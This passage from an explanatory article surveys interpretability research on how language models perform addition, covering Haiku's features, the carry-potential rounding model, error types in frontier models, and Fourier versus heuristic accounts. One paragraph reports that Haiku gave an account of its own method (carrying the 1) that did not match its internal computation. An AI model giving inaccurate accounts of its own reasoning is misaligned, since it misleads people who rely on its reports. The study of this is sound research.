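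The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorized addition table. The stand-in needs a step like this because, as with the circle of period 2, adding a contribution from a to one from b is not enough. A unit that only adds these contributions and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be active only for sums equal to 5. Every unit in the stand-in has this limitation, so the table-like features may reflect the stand-in as well as Haiku.

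The researchers then changed features in Haiku itself by reversing their signs. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The last digit was wrong but the tens digit was still correct, as expected if a separate path supplies the size of the answer. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91. Adding the other digit to itself doesn't explain both errors, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 but 6 + 6 ends in 2, not 1.

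A cleaner test used text without sums. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year, which is 1995 (36 + 1959). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is the error expected from the table entry for 9 and 9, because their sum ends in 8.

This evidence has gaps. The stand-in doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, and its largest version for Haiku had an error of about 22%. The researchers grouped the features by hand and tested the two paths in detail on only one sum. They also caused the errors in those tests deliberately, so the tests don't show which sums Haiku gets wrong on its own.

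When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described a different method. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced this conversation too and found the same features as in the plain sum. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learns to add through a separate process. This is only one conversation, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's statement that it carried the 1 as evidence that it did.

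### A carry that the model rounds

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model writing a long sum from left to right estimates each carry on a continuous scale and then rounds down.

Take 123 + 392 + 136. For the carry into the hundreds column, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the scale reads 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. In general the quantity is

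Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Wen and colleagues call Φ the carry potential. They assume that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

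where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, which gives a graph shaped like a row of bathtubs.

To test this, Wen and colleagues gave 10,000 problems, each with three 10-digit numbers, to Qwen3-4B, which uses a separate token for each digit. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that earlier errors couldn't cause later ones. The error rate followed the predicted shape with an R² of 0.80 and a σ of about 0.05. At that noise level, the formula gives an error rate of 16% when Φ is 0.05 from a whole number, 2.3% at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.2. At the digit position they examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors were off by one.

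The noise (σ) grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a carry halfway between two thresholds should be wrong about 5% of the time. The bathtub pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with an R² of about 0.7.

Wen and colleagues also found that the vectors in Qwen3-4B's final layer cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and within each cluster by the true carry. The vectors for most carry errors lie between clusters. In the four cases shown, vectors near a boundary needed a smaller change to produce a different digit than vectors deep inside a cluster. This is weaker evidence than the pattern of errors, because the final layer determines the digits' logits directly. A vector would lie near the boundary between 4 and 5 whenever those digits had similar logits, whatever the cause.

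Their correction method uses two probes on the same vector, one to read the last digit of the column's own sum and one to estimate Φ. The method replaces the model's digit if it does not equal the column's digit plus a plausible carry. The tolerance in the table is how far Φ may be from its estimate before the method rules out a carry.

| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Digits right | Whole sums right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept |
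|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | 28.1% | – | – |
| One probe for the correct digit | 89.1% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 87.3% | 23.2% | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Two probes, tolerance 0.1 | 89.6% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 98.1% |

The gain is modest, and on Qwen3-8B the single probe did slightly better. In a variation on the experiment, the researchers replaced one of the probe's estimates with the true value. The method got 96.0% of digits right with the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column sum, so the carry is evidently the weak point. But a probe trained to estimate Φ can succeed even if the model itself never rounds Φ.

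### Carries and misalignment in larger models

Experiments on larger models support part of this account. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Two main kinds of error together accounted for 88% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 92% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% of those from GPT-5.

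In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. These totals include the column's incoming carry, so they are exactly the cases in which Φ is within 0.1 of the threshold at 1. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind, and they seemed to occur independently of each other. If the model fails on each close carry with probability p, it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the results largely fitted this formula.

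In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, its answer might begin like the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. Noise in the carry cannot explain misalignment errors, because the model has matched up the wrong digits.

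The rounding formula doesn't work for multiplication either. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two 2-digit numbers, and it did worse than assuming a constant error rate (R² = −1.74). Across all their problems, though, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

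A model would make such errors if it kept a digit's remainder after division by 2 but lost its remainder after division by 5. The errors therefore fit a representation with separate periods, although Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in small Llama and Gemma models, which solved far fewer problems. In the two highest columns of the products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one instead.

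### Rules and waves in the same neuron

A neuron that is active only when a sum ends in 7 looks like a simple rule. But if d is the sum minus 7, the same activity is exactly

(1/10) · [1 + 2cos(2πd/10) + 2cos(4πd/10) + 2cos(6πd/10) + 2cos(8πd/10) + cos(πd)]

Like other patterns that repeat every ten numbers, it combines several periods, so the neuron can be part of several Fourier features at once.

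Conversely, a wave can pass Nikankin and colleagues' test for a rule, so the test can't distinguish the two. Suppose a neuron's contribution to the right answer is a single wave of period 10 in the sum, with its peak at 7. The 10% of problems to which it contributes most are those whose sums end in 7, so it passes the test perfectly. Similarly, a wave of period 100 that peaks between 54 and 55 passes perfectly as a rule for sums with a 5 in the tens place.

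Kantamneni and Tegmark used waves to describe GPT-J's neurons, and found that neurons whose activity varies periodically with the sum often promote answers with the same period. Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons in Llama do the same. A period of 200 was surprisingly common in the answers that GPT-J's neurons promote, and it may help to separate sums below 100 from larger ones. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a range rule, and in Haiku it would belong to the path that estimates rough size.

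Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Some neurons they studied support this view. One in Llama3-8B is most active in subtraction when the result is a multiple of 8. Circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 cannot produce that pattern, because they represent 8 and 108 identically and 108 is not a multiple of 8. Another neuron responds when the two operands are equal. Anthropic's researchers also found features in Haiku for numbers that begin with certain digits, which they could not describe as waves.

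Whether such a collection of heuristics counts as an algorithm depends partly on what we mean by the word. Reading a sum from several circles also involves adding up separate contributions, one for each period. The result is a general method if these contributions cover all sums evenly, but "bag of heuristics" is a better description if the model handles some sums poorly because it never learned the rules for them.

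The accounts of Haiku and Qwen3 are also similar, because both describe a model that combines an exact remainder with a rough quantity. Haiku combines the last digit of the sum with the sum's approximate size, and Qwen3 combines the last digit of the column's sum with an estimated carry. Part of the difference comes from the tokens, since Haiku writes 95 in one step and Qwen3 writes one digit at a time.

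### Where the predictions differ

The accounts predict different errors for sums near a carry. If a model computes the last digit of a sum exactly but estimates the sum's size with some noise, it could output the number nearest its estimate that has that last digit. Its answer would then be off by ten whenever the estimate is off by more than 5, which is equally likely for every sum. A model that rounds an estimated carry instead should fail mostly near the threshold for a carry. It should make many more errors on 36 + 54, where Φ is 1.0, than on 36 + 59, where Φ is 1.5.

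For long numbers, the results of Wen and colleagues and of Bie and colleagues clearly favour a threshold. The studies of Haiku and Llama3-8B did not sort natural errors on short sums in this way. GPT-J would be convenient for such a test because it got only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues' additions right, which leaves plenty of errors to sort.

Even for long numbers, the shape of the threshold is not settled. Bie and colleagues' formula gives every close carry the same chance of failure. With a σ of 0.05, the rounding formula gives an error rate of 42% when Φ is 0.99 and about 4% when it is 0.91. Sorting the close carries by the digits further to the right would show which formula is more accurate.

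If a model represents digits on a circle of period 10, then 9 is next to 0, so the model should slip from 9 to 0 as easily as from 4 to 5. Wen and colleagues found 9 and 0 far apart in Qwen's final layer, and think this makes such slips unlikely. A simpler reason may be that turning a 9 into a 0 would also require raising the previous digit, which the model has already written.

Removing one period should also show whether a model uses rules or waves. If a model has a rule for sums that end in 7, removing it should harm only those sums. If the model uses waves, removing the whole circle of period 10 takes away some support for the right answer to every sum, so it should reduce accuracy about equally on all sums. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing neurons did more harm to matching problems, which seems to favour rules. But several neurons can share one circle, each active over a different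 part of it, so removing a few of them would also harm some sums more than others.

Researchers have removed whole groups of waves from GPT-2-XL and two parity neurons from Llama, and both models made errors of the expected size. But a model with a full set of rules for remainders and ranges would make the same errors. Removing all the circles would be a better test, because it would show how much the neurons for equal operands or multiples of 8 can do without them. Results for GPT-J suggest they can do little, since removing the helix from its number vectors damaged addition about as badly as removing the entire vectors.

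The most direct test for patchy coverage would be to give a model sums that were not in its training data. A wave fitted to some sums also applies to the others, whereas rules learned one at a time may not cover every sum. Small networks have both passed and failed such tests, but for most language models, nobody outside the developer knows which sums were in the training text.

Pythia is an exception because its training text is public. One could count how often each sum occurs in that text and check whether Pythia's errors cluster on the missing sums. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia's rule neurons emerged gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps, with no sign of an earlier method that they replaced. This does not settle the matter, because the circles in Nanda and colleagues' small network also formed gradually.
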